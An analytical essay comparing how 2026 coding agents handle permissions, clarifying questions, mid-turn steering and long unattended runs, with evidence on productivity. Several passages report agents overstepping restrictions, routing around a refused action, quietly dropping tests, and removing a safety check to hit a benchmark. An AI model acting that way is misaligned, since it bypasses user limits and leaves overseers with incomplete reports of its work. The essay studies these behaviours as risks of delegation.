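# Autonomy and steering in AI coding agents, and what the design choices show about vendors' incentives

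## What coding agents do and how a user can control them

A coding agent is a language model that completes software tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands in a loop. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, changes them and checks the result. Two prominent examples in 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A user can delegate, which means giving the agent a whole task and judging the finished result, or steer, which means watching the agent and redirecting it while it works.

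*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces coding agents from autocomplete tools such as the early GitHub Copilot, through assistants inside the code editor, to systems that plan changes in several steps, run commands and revise their own output. Autocomplete offered one suggestion at a time, which the programmer accepted or ignored. An agent can return a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project into another that other people can discuss and review before the merge. In an example from *AIDev* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, Copilot, by then an agent itself, opened a pull request and made a further change to address a human reviewer's comment. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub at the start of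 December 2026 and found a public sign of an agent in 17.8% of them. The real share may be higher, since users of Claude Code, for one, can switch off the line that credits it.

### The agent loop

In its documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, Anthropic works through a small repair. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", and the following happens:

1. The program around the model sends it the request, together with a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before anything the user writes) and a list of the tools available.
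2. The model asks for a run of the project's tests. The program runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures.
3. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file that holds its tests. Had the user named no file, it would first have searched the project for the right ones.
4. The model asks for an edit to auth.ts and then for another test run. All three tests pass.
5. The model writes a short report that the bug is fixed, asks for nothing further, and the loop ends.

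The surrounding program, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, tools and permission rules. A tool call is a request from the model for the harness to carry out an action. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle at OpenAI. At every step, the model produces either a tool call or a message for the user. After a tool call, the harness performs the action, adds the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again.

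The model only produces text. Liu and colleagues, who analyzed the publicly available source code of one version of Claude Code, found that the model never touches the file system or the network directly. The harness reads each tool call and checks it against the permission rules before executing it. The researchers argue that even a model manipulated by an attacker therefore cannot override the harness's checks. This holds only for actions that the harness confines. Codex, for example, has a sandbox that sets enforced limits on the files and network addresses an agent can reach, but as of January 2026 it applied only to the command-line tool that Codex provides. According to Bolin, tools that users connected from outside servers had to enforce their own limits.

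The harness samples the model's output, so a second attempt at the same request may take a different path, and an early difference can affect every later step. How much the results differ between attempts at the same task is called run-to-run variance. The text that the model must process grows with each tool call. Vendors measure that text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and many charge by the token (metered billing) instead of, or on top of, a flat monthly fee. A model can take in only so many tokens at once. When a session approaches the limit, the harness replaces the older conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that this may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation, such as "do not touch the database". It advises users to put lasting rules in a project file, which the harness loads again with every request.

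Bolin uses "turn" to mean the whole stretch from the user's message until the agent stops and hands back control, however many tool calls it contains. Anthropic's developer documentation uses the word for a single pass through the loop, so the repair of auth.ts counts as four turns there and as one for Bolin. Bolin's sense is more useful for discussing control because it covers the whole period in which the agent acts before the user gets the work back. Anthropic's own researchers use Bolin's sense when they measure how long Claude Code works alone.

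### Four dimensions of control

An agent's freedom during a turn is commonly described on a single scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They also argue that developers choose the level. It need not match the agent's capability, since a very capable agent can still consult its user before every action and a weak one can run unattended on simple work.

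That second argument is persuasive, but the single scale combines things that a developer can set separately. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a consultant can send the agent messages and pause it. An approver mostly waits for the agent to hit an obstacle or need approval for a consequential action. An observer has only an emergency off-switch. Each change of level therefore alters the approval rules, how often the agent asks questions and how the user can intervene. This may be adequate for the certificates that Feng and colleagues have in mind, which would state an agent's maximum autonomy, but it is less helpful to a programmer choosing settings. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) makes the related complaint that most debates about autonomy confuse how far a single agent may go with how well a person coordinates many. Even for a single agent, there are four separate questions: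 which actions run without permission, whether the agent asks questions or presses on, whether the user can redirect it mid-turn, and how long it works before handing back.

A **permission prompt** lets the user approve or refuse a single action before it runs. In Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can exempt particular commands, such as the one that runs the tests. They can also have a separate model review actions and approve or block them. When the user or the reviewing model refuses an action, the harness returns the refusal to the coding model as the result of the tool call, and the coding model then typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

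**Questions.** Permission prompts come from the harness, which applies a rule. An agent may also stop because the model asks a question, but no rule guarantees that it will. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an experimental coding agent that reports the two kinds of interruption separately. In a small comparison, the researchers wrote a cautious developer's preferences into Claude Code's instruction file and gave it two programming tasks. A second model, acting as judge, found four changes that called for a check-in under those preferences. Claude Code stopped for two of them and made the other two without asking. Hedwig, which enforces check-ins in the harness, stopped for all four, but also stopped twice unnecessarily. Four changes are very few, and the researchers were testing their own tool, but the result fits the design, since the harness enforces its rules while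 an instruction file only influences the model.

How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on the harness, not only on the model. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks, with part of the instructions removed or made ambiguous. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of these runs in one harness, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. What happened when agents continued without asking depended on what was missing. Without a clear goal, they mostly failed to finish. Without the restrictions on what they were allowed to do, they finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but stayed within the intended restrictions in only 4.7% of runs. The agents can't fairly be called disobedient, since the request no longer stated those restrictions, but a user who checked only whether the work was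 done would have noticed nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted operations first, because agents so rarely ask about them.

**Redirection.** In *Steering and queueing messages in the Copilot SDK*, GitHub describes two ways to handle a message that the user sends while the agent is busy. A steering message enters the conversation within the same turn, before the next query to the model, while a queued message waits until the turn is over and then starts a new one. Kiro, another coding agent, has a key that switches between the two, according to its August 2026 guide, *Queue steering*. Most harnesses also let the user stop the agent.

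Steering is often delayed, because a tool call that has already begun will usually finish before the model receives the correction. A correction also does not undo what the agent has already done. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but Anthropic notes that this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Some agents outside programming offer much less control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents of various kinds, found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for only 20 of them, and limited opportunities to intervene during a task with agents that operate a web browser.

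**Duration.** A turn can end because the model judges the task complete, needs something from the user, is interrupted by the user, or reaches a preset limit. Developers who build on Claude Code can cap the number of passes through the loop or the money spent. A cap of two passes would have stopped the repair of auth.ts before the edit. Most turns in interactive use are short. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) put the median in Claude Code at around 45 seconds. Anthropic's researchers call duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a faster model would do the same work in less time and so appear less autonomous.

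### Why autonomy and steering are not opposites

Imagine two agents at work on the login bug, both of which start rewriting a shared library that the user wanted left alone.

The first agent runs every command without asking, but it accepts messages at any time. The user sees the library file open, types "leave the library alone, the fault is in auth.ts", and the agent changes course before its next step. It may already have made some edits to the library, which the user will need to have reversed. The second agent asks before each command, but it holds all messages until it has finished. Its user can refuse the edit to the library before it does any damage, but can't explain why until the agent has finished. The model receives only the harness's rejection of that one action, and may well propose the same change by another route, which the user must also refuse.

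The first agent counts as more autonomous on the usual scale, but its user has more influence over the direction of the work, while the second agent's user has more influence over each action. Neither agent's settings determine whether it asks questions when a request is unclear, and the first agent could run for one minute or three hours.

The first agent is close to existing practice. GitHub's sample code for developers automatically approves every permission request, starts a long change to a login system, and then sends a correction while the agent is working. The second agent is harder to find in pure form, partly because vendors have seen the problem. In Copilot's command-line version, GitHub lets users attach feedback when they reject a request, so they can steer the agent as well as refuse it.

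Usage data also support treating permission and redirection as separate parts of autonomy. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. If autonomy were one quantity, users who granted more of it should have interrupted less. The reason for the pattern is uncertain. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop checking each action and step in when something goes wrong, but they may also bring harder tasks. The data come from one vendor's product at a time when it asked for approval by default.

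The dimensions are distinct but not wholly independent. An agent that needs a person's approval every few seconds cannot work through the night, however long a turn its developer allows. An agent that asks many questions will also return control to the user sooner.

Delegation and steering, by contrast, describe what the user does, and most coding agents allow both. Anthropic recommends both in the same guide, telling users that they can redirect Claude at any point and that they should leave the details to it as they would to a capable colleague. Many people mix the two within a single task. Osmani regards this as the ordinary case in mid-2026, with the programmer handing over a bounded task that has a clear definition of done, then staying nearby and able to interrupt but mostly not doing so. Commenting on a finished pull request is part of delegation, even though the agent may revise its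 work in response, because the turn is over and the reviewer is judging a result.

Delegating and steering nevertheless require different things from a product. A user who delegates needs long turns, few prompts, and an agent that asks about important missing details before acting on a guess. A user who steers needs an agent that shows its work as it goes and responds quickly to corrections. Delegating also requires the user's attention before and after the run, while steering requires it throughout.

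## How the leading coding agents differ in design

At the start of 2026, users often described Claude Code as the agent that checked in with them and Codex as the one that worked alone. Anthropic and OpenAI then each moved towards the other's approach. By late November, Claude Code started most interactive sessions without routine permission prompts, and Codex had begun to take corrections mid-turn, although in September OpenAI still advised users to approve the riskier actions themselves.

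Google replaced its command-line agent, Gemini CLI, with Antigravity CLI. It planned to stop serving free users and individual subscribers through Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0*. Organizations with enterprise licences and developers with paid access keys could keep using the older tool, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).

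SpaceX acquired Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in August and renamed it Grok Build at the end of November. SpaceX already had a separate terminal agent with that name. Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) that the editor kept Cursor's harness, and AlternativeTo reported in *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) that the terminal agent now runs on it too. Cursor's documentation from a few days before the renaming is therefore a reasonable guide to Grok Build's permission rules in early December.

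### Default settings in late 2026

The table compares the four products on the dimensions of control under their default settings. Each row is dated by its main documentation: Anthropic's *Permission modes*, OpenAI's *Permission modes*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*. An automated reviewer is a separate model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user.

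The last row covers Codex cloud, which works in a container on OpenAI's servers. The user gives it a task and gets back a set of changes to review and turn into a pull request. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the agent's limits.

| Agent and date | What runs without the user's permission | Questions | Redirection during a turn | When it hands back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 24 November 2026 | Most actions, subject to an automated reviewer | Anthropic discourages stops for clarification, unless the request depends on them | The agent reads new messages as it works | When the model finishes; repeated blocks by the reviewer bring back permission prompts |
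| Codex on the user's machine, 3 September 2026 | Edits and routine commands in a sandboxed workspace; it asks before going outside or online | OpenAI reported fewer clarifying questions in February | The agent reads new messages as it works, an option introduced in February | When the model finishes; it pauses for approval at the sandbox boundary |
| Cursor (now Grok Build), 24 November 2026 | Commands on the user's list and commands that work in the sandbox; an automated reviewer judges the rest | In February, Cursor's prompt favoured stating assumptions and continuing | In the original Grok Build terminal tool, the user could rewrite a plan before work began | When the model finishes; it may ask about an action that the reviewer blocked |
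| Antigravity CLI, 10 September 2026 | Little beyond reading, unless the user has approved it in advance | The agent can present a plan for approval | The user can interrupt and type a new prompt | When a plan is ready, and again when the task is complete |
| Codex cloud, 26 May 2026 | Work inside an isolated container, offline by default | The user sets out the task at the start | Early users sent follow-up requests by chat | When the changes are ready for review |

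Suppose an agent has fixed the login bug and is about to run the project's tests, then download a missing package. With its default settings, Antigravity CLI asks before running either command. Codex runs the tests without asking if they stay within the workspace, but asks before the download because its sandbox has no network access. Cursor will probably run both without asking, since its sandbox allows connections to common package registries. Claude Code does not routinely ask about either, but its automated reviewer can block a command that looks dangerous.

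Google's default mode, request-review, is the most cautious of the four on paper, because Google describes it as pausing before file changes as well as commands. In *Antigravity CLI missing Gemini CLI features*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user who had to migrate from Gemini CLI reported that Antigravity CLI edited files without asking, and was unsure whether Google intended this. One report does not establish a general fault, but anyone who relies on the prompt to protect files should test it first, particularly as Google leaves the sandbox off by default. Users can also choose a mode that runs commands automatically inside a sandbox, one that never asks, or a strict one that asks before anything except reading.

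Users redirect Antigravity CLI by interrupting it. In an early version, the tool could lose or reject a new prompt typed immediately after the user pressed Esc to interrupt the agent, according to a changelog distributed through Fedora Copr, a hosting service for software packages. Google later fixed the fault.

Cloud agents need fewer permission prompts because they work on a machine that holds little that belongs to the user. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval. OpenAI lets Codex cloud use the network during setup to install what the project needs, then removes any stored passwords and keys before the agent starts work.

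All four products also let the user review a plan before work begins, so the user can settle the direction of a task and then leave the agent alone. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally can't make edits until the user accepts it. Antigravity CLI saves its plan as a file that the user can open, comment on and approve. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build* describes a similar review in the original terminal tool, where the user could comment on individual steps or rewrite the whole plan. Codex users can switch to a read-only mode to plan without making changes.

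### The system prompts in February 2026

The system prompt partly determines whether a model stops to ask a question or does more than the user wanted. *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy*, published by the software firm nilenso in February 2026, compares the prompts of Codex and Claude Code, with shorter notes on Gemini CLI and Cursor's command-line agent.

In a prompt section on autonomy and persistence, OpenAI instructed its general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.2, to "persist until the task is fully handled end-to-end within the current turn". They were to keep trying when a tool call failed, and to hand control back to the user only when they were sure they had solved the problem. Anthropic instead gave Claude Code a tool for asking the user questions. In its prompt, Anthropic encouraged the model to use the tool when instructions were ambiguous, when it wanted to check an assumption,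 or when it had to choose between ways of building something.

OpenAI's prompt instructed the model to assume that users wanted the code changed, and to make the change instead of describing it, unless they were clearly asking a question or making a plan. If a user wrote only "the login page keeps timing out", these instructions favoured fixing the code immediately. Anthropic allowed Claude to be proactive only once the user had asked for something, and warned it against surprising the user with further actions. If the user had asked how to fix the timeout, both prompts would have favoured answering before making any edits.

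OpenAI and Anthropic both asked their models for restraint in existing projects, where much professional programming takes place. Anthropic warned Claude against over-engineering in general; a bug fix, for example, did not call for a clean-up of the surrounding code. OpenAI encouraged its model to be ambitious and creative in a brand-new project, but told it to do exactly what the user had asked, with "surgical precision", in an existing one. nilenso doubts that this last instruction had enough effect on OpenAI's model, given how many others encouraged the opposite.

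Google gave Gemini CLI different instructions on how independently to act, depending on the mode the user chose. In interactive mode, the model had to confirm with the user before taking any significant action beyond the request. In non-interactive mode, where nobody could answer, it had to use its own judgement and avoid asking for more information. Cursor's instructions were closer to OpenAI's: "State assumptions and continue; don't stop for approval unless you're blocked."

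nilenso concludes that Codex put completing the task first, while Claude Code put the user's consent first. That is a fair summary of the prompts, but it may not describe how the agents behaved, because training also shapes a model's behaviour and the prompt doesn't show its effects. The prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex, a model that OpenAI had specialized for coding, was about half as long as GPT-5.2's and omitted the passages on autonomy and ambition. nilenso considers it very likely that OpenAI had instead trained persistence into the model, whose release notes described it as made for long-running tasks.

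The presence of an instruction can also mislead. A vendor may add a rule because the model tends to do the opposite, so the many warnings against over-engineering could mean that Claude was prone to it. nilenso allows for this reading when it says that prompts reveal a product's "scars" as well as its values.

A better test would hold the model constant and change its instructions. nilenso reports "observable differences" after running Claude Code with Codex's system prompt, but gives no measurements. The comparison of four harnesses by Huang and colleagues is firmer evidence that the harness matters, but it does not show how much of the difference came from prompt wording.

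### The announcements of 5 February 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced new models on 5 February, and each emphasized a quality its coding agent was less known for. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) presented the model as "an interactive collaborator". Codex would now give frequent updates, and the user could ask questions, discuss approaches and change its direction without waiting for a final result. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 was designed for longer-running work and would plan more carefully and need "less back-and-forth from the user".

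In meetpateltech's Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a commenter called Rperry2174 quoted OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements and argued that the two products were diverging in philosophy. The commenter thought OpenAI was building for people who want to stay involved and correct the agent as it works, and Anthropic for people who would rather hand over a large piece of work and review the result. Rperry2174 compared this to a real division among engineers and wondered whether later models would specialize further.

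Several people replied that their experience was the reverse. One wrote that Claude Code tended to build things with the user, while Codex tended to go off alone and come back with opinions. Another pointed out that Codex thought for much longer before answering. A third recalled that Codex began as a web application in which the user submitted a task and let it run in a container. Rperry2174 agreed that this was true of early Codex but said the new announcements suggested a move in the opposite direction.

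Other commenters thought each firm was fixing its own weakness. WilcoKruijer thought users' accounts differed from the announcements because users were describing the previous models, while the announcements described what the vendors had worked on since. On this reading, the products were converging. stingraycharles thought OpenAI was advertising interaction because Codex had lacked it, while Claude Code had offered it from the start, and saw nothing deeply philosophical in this.

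The repair explanation fits OpenAI's announcement better than a split does. The announcement promoted both interaction and independence. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had worked on two games autonomously over millions of tokens, with only generic follow-up prompts such as "improve the game". It also said testers were happier because the model made more progress per turn and asked fewer clarifying questions. Users of the Codex app still had to turn steering on in the settings.

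The thread is weaker evidence. Its participants chose to comment, few described a particular task, and some contradicted the majority. One had seen Claude Code go silent for 20 minutes, and another found that Codex asked for confirmation at every decision when working from a plan. A third suggested that Codex felt slower because of how OpenAI served its models. If so, part of the apparent difference in independence was only a difference in waiting time.

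### What changed after February

OpenAI moved quickly to let users redirect Codex mid-turn. One commenter in meetpateltech's thread said that Codex had previously only queued messages, while Claude Code read them and adjusted as it worked. On 25 February, OpenAI's engineers removed the steering switch from Codex's code and wrote that all code should now assume steering was enabled. At about the same time, they changed the code so that the model could use a tool to ask the user questions in Codex's default mode. By 25 November, OpenAI was offering something similar to outside developers. The menu beside its *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* listed a guide to mid-turn steering among the core concepts for people building on its models.

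Claude Code's earlier lead was not complete. When it started subagents, helper agents that take on parts of a task, one user in the thread often had to press Esc several times to make a correction. This stopped all the subagents, even if the user only wanted to add a small guideline. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had recently made subagents easier to steer by letting users attach instructions when they reject an action.

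Permissions changed more slowly, and Anthropic went further than OpenAI. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called the existing default "purposefully conservative" because it asked for approval of every file write and shell command. Auto mode, which lets an automated reviewer make those decisions, began as a preview for Team customers on 24 March and became generally available on 10 July. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans from 14 August, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced a week earlier. On 22 October, Anthropic said most other Claude apps would follow. By 24 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, on every plan and through every cloud provider.

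Sessions still start in Manual mode if they use older models that do not support auto mode, or if they belong to organizations that have applied the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Users who had set their own default kept it, although Claude Code may prompt them once about switching.

OpenAI released its own automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would let Codex "work longer with fewer approvals and safer execution". On its alignment blog, OpenAI wrote that a team of agents is much less productive when it has to stop every few minutes for authorization. On 7 August, the day of Anthropic's announcement, a new version of Codex's command-line tool added an approve-for-me option, which turns on the automated reviewer without editing the configuration file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). OpenAI did not make Auto-review the default, and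 in September it still recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks.

Cursor moved in the same direction in May. On 22 May it stopped offering Ask Every Time mode to new users, though they could still get the same effect by leaving the list of approved commands empty. A week later it introduced its own Auto-review as the recommended default. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* promised that the agent would "work for longer with fewer approval prompts and safer execution", nearly the same words OpenAI had used in April. By then both companies offered the same feature, and Anthropic also promoted auto mode as a way to leave the agent working for longer.

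Claude Code's approach to asking questions changed along with its permissions. In February, Anthropic's prompt encouraged the model to ask when it was unsure. In November, the default mode encouraged it to keep working without asking for clarification unless the user's prompt explicitly relied on such questions. Moving from Manual mode to auto mode therefore changes both who approves actions and how readily the agent asks about the task. A user who only wants fewer permission prompts may also get fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding. By contrast, Anthropic's Proactive output style makes Claude act more independently while keeping the permission prompts on.

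### How far the products converged

Codex and Claude Code converged most clearly in letting users redirect the agent. Claude Code's users could already do this when OpenAI added it to Codex, where it became a normal part of the product within weeks. Both products also came to offer an automated reviewer and a way to plan before editing. In late 2026, a programmer picking one of them no longer had to choose between steering and long unattended runs.

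Claude Code's default permissions initially gave it less independence than Codex, but by November they gave it more, assuming that OpenAI kept its September recommendation. In March, Claude Code asked a person about every edit and command, including those inside the project. Codex's documentation from May shows a default that already allowed edits and commands within the workspace and asked only about actions beyond it. By November, Claude Code normally didn't ask a person about actions inside or outside the workspace.

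It is harder to tell whether the agents are converging in how often they ask questions. The changes to Claude Code's instructions and to Codex's question tool suggest that they are, but these changes show only what the vendors intended. Counts of how often the current versions stop to ask on the same tasks would be much better evidence. OpenAI's finding about fewer clarifying questions covered one model in February and relied on simple text-matching rules that the model itself wrote to search the session logs.

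The largest remaining difference between Codex and Claude Code is how they handle actions that reach outside the project. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that the agent should be productive within a boundary and that riskier actions should stop for review. By default, the operating system enforces that boundary and the user reviews the exceptions. Claude Code relies by default on an automated reviewer. Its sandbox for shell commands is separate, and users can combine it with auto mode. By default, Cursor uses both a sandbox and an automated reviewer, while Google's agent relies on the user's approval.

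This affects which product a user can leave running unattended without preparation. If Codex needs to download a package at midnight, by default it waits until somebody approves the request, and the user loses some hours of work. Claude Code is likely to continue unless its reviewer model flags the download as dangerous, so its user accepts the risk that the model will approve something a person would have refused.

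Anthropic's defaults are more cautious for scripts. When a developer runs Claude Code non-interactively, for example as one step in an automated process, recent versions start in Manual mode. Because no one is there to answer a permission prompt, the harness denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance or chosen auto mode. So Anthropic trusts the reviewer by default only when a user is probably nearby. For scripts, OpenAI recommends running Codex in its workspace sandbox. Antigravity CLI accepts a single prompt when run non-interactively, and the conversation can't be continued.

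The products also differ in how they move existing users to an automated reviewer. Enabling Auto-review in the ChatGPT desktop app only adds the mode to a menu, and the user must still select it. Some of Claude Code's permission prompts include a separate option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. Cursor's approval prompt had a box marked "Enable Auto-review" that was already ticked. In *Run mode not respected*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, a user objected that approving one command with the box ticked had changed the setting for all future work. A reply conceded that the prompt was not clear enough on consent, but said that Cursor would remember if a user unticked the box and stressed that riskier commands would still go through further checks. Even so, a user who meant to approve one command could end up being asked to approve far fewer in future.

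Finally, Grok Build differs from the vendors' own agents in the range of models it runs. AlternativeTo reported in December that the terminal tool now supported models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models, and that access to OpenAI's models continued for the time being. Smith (2026) noted in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that it can run agents in parallel. Users who switch models keep the same harness and permission rules, but the behaviour that nilenso could not see in the prompts changes with the model, so the new one may ask more questions or attempt more than the old one did.

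## The case for delegating whole tasks

By late 2026, a user of any leading coding agent could hand over a whole task and come back to a finished change. People who prefer this approach argue that an engineer's time costs more than the model's work, that an agent with tests can correct its own mistakes, and that a finished change is easier to judge than a stream of small steps. They add that one person can run several agents at once only if none of them needs constant watching.

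### The argument for leaving the agent alone

In meetpateltech's thread on GPT-5.3-Codex, a commenter called vidarh wrote, "My time costs far more than the models." Engineers at OpenAI reason the same way. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a team there that built an internal product without writing any code by hand, and calls human time and attention "our one truly scarce resource".

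At ordinary levels of use, a coding agent costs less than an engineer. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set no limit on tokens. In April 2026, the company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, which would pay for less than nine hours of an engineer's work at an assumed $100 an hour. But the gap is narrowing. The average was $42 in July 2025, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold between then and April 2026. Heavy use can cost far more than a salary. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, quote a Fortune report on a Meta employee whose 281 billion tokens in 30 days could have cost over $1.4 million.

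Saving the user's attention is worthwhile only if the agent can work without it. Another commenter in the thread, who works on the performance of large systems, thought it could if it was able to check its own work. The commenter advised users to give the agent tools to run the code and to tell whether each attempt came closer to the goal, and, where no check exists, to "let it write tests and benchmark itself". The commenter promised success only where the criteria were well defined and measurable.

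Lopopolo's team extended this method to work that usually needs a person at the screen. Codex could start its own copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs. It could then reproduce a bug, fix it and confirm the fix. Single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

A sceptic in the thread, rapind, said Claude still ignored the project's conventions, wrote slow code and did more than the user had asked. Sometimes it gave up on writing tests and mentioned this only in text that quickly scrolled past. vidarh replied that nobody needed to watch the agent to catch these faults, because a reviewer could find them all in the finished change. Before that review, the agent could run linters, which check code for style and common errors, and have other agents review its work.

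A finished change also gives the reviewer more information. A permission prompt shows one command, while a pull request shows all the edits together and can include the test results. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, Russo (2026), an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, describes planning a task with the agent, leaving it to implement and test, and usually first seeing the code in the pull request. Russo then reviews it like another developer's work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people judge a whole proposal more carefully, although most of the permission requests were probably harmless.

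Reviewers may still not look closely. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled as AI-written code spread. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse or repair merged changes more often than before, which is somewhat reassuring, but neither measure captures faults that nobody has noticed. Kraishan (2026) found in *Not All Agents Are Equal* that developers in public projects reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as human ones, based on data ending in July 2025.

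Part of the case for delegating whole tasks is that people can run more agents at once when each needs less attention. If each agent needs one minute of attention in every four, a user can run at most four, even if switching between them takes no time. If each needs only 15 minutes in a three-hour run, for the instructions and the review, the user could run twelve. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, report a similar limit at OpenAI, where most engineers could comfortably manage three to five interactive sessions before they forgot which session was doing what. The team built Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on a project board, restarts agents that stall and leaves people to review the results.

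More agents do not help if their tasks overlap. Osmani warns that they then produce conflicting edits and make the same decisions twice, so each agent needs its own piece of the work. Review time also limits the number of agents. If each of those three-hour runs needs 30 minutes of attention instead of 15, the limit falls from twelve agents to six.

### What careful delegators supply instead of watching

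Osmani recommends writing a contract before each run. It covers the outcome, what the agent may and may not change, the tools it may use, the evidence it must return, when it should consult a person, and a budget. It also includes a stopping condition, ideally one that a program can measure, such as "make the page usable within one second" rather than "improve the user experience."

Rules that apply to every task go into files in the project. Lopopolo's team first put everything into one large instruction file, which crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with about 100 lines that point to more detailed documents, and turned important rules into automatic checks. When a check fails, the error message includes instructions for the agent to fix the problem.

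Some evidence suggests that written rules help. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted coding agents with similar projects that had not. After adoption, cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard code is to follow, rose by 27% in projects that kept files of written instructions or other agent settings alongside the code, and by 53% in projects without them. The researchers caution that disciplined teams may both write such files and review code more strictly. Very few projects had the files before adopting agents, which also makes it harder to credit the files with the difference.

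Tests can replace watching the agent work only to the extent that they check the right things, and the agent often writes the tests itself. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared agent-supported and human-written contributions across 114,134 merged Java pull requests and left open whether agents affect the quality of tests.

Careful delegators start again when a result is wrong. A commenter called jaggederest rarely corrects an agent as it works, but reviews the result, fixes the specification, resets the branch to its starting point and runs the task again. The new attempt starts without the errors that built up over the failed run, and the better specification remains for later tasks. This feels "incredibly painful" at first, jaggederest admits.

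Performance work suits this method well. Suppose a web service takes 2 seconds to start, and its owner wants to bring that below 800 milliseconds, a target that Lopopolo mentions as suitable for Codex. The owner specifies the median of 20 starts on the same machine, restricts edits to the startup code, forbids changes to the tests or the benchmark, and allows three hours. The run might go like this:

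1. The agent finds that loading page templates takes up much of the time, and changes the service to load each one when a visitor first needs it. Startup falls to 1.3 seconds and every test passes, so the agent keeps the change.
2. It removes a check that the database is reachable. Startup falls to 0.7 seconds, but a test fails because the service must refuse to start without its database. The agent restores the check.
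3. It runs the database check alongside other startup work. Startup takes 0.75 seconds and every test passes, so the agent stops and opens a pull request with the timings.

The owner reads one set of edits and never sees the failed attempt. This worked because somebody had already written the database test. Without it, the agent would have stopped after the second step with a faster but worse service. The specification also has a gap, since the first visitor now waits for a template to load and no test measures that delay. A careful reviewer might notice the delay, add a time limit for the first page load, and run the task again.

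According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro already runs research agents overnight in auto mode. The agents try to improve evaluation metrics and return finished pull requests for review by morning.

### Evidence that delegators produce more

When Anthropic announced in August that auto mode would become the default, it reported that Team and Enterprise users who had adopted the mode shipped about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic did not say who the comparison group was, what period the figure covered, or whether it had adjusted for differences between the groups.

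Those differences could be large, because these users had chosen auto mode. They may have been more productive already, or had better tests and more routine work to hand over. A developer with many changes to ship also has more reason to turn off the prompts. A study by He and colleagues found that early adopters of AI coding tools were producing more pull requests than other developers even before adoption, by nearly two standard deviations. In a simple comparison of the two groups, that gap would have looked like an effect of the tools.

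Several 2026 studies used better comparisons. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in the second week of January. They estimated how much these adopters would have merged without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never used either one. The adopters merged 24% more than estimated over the next four months, with a plausible range of about 15% to 34%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date in October, they found no effect. The engineers had still chosen to adopt the tools, and the researchers work for a company that sells one of them.

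He et al. compared developers' output before and after they began using AI, relative to coworkers' output in the same months. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled at the company, but the researchers' main estimate is that AI increased them by about 46%. Two alternative methods gave smaller, statistically uncertain estimates of the effect of adopting AI.

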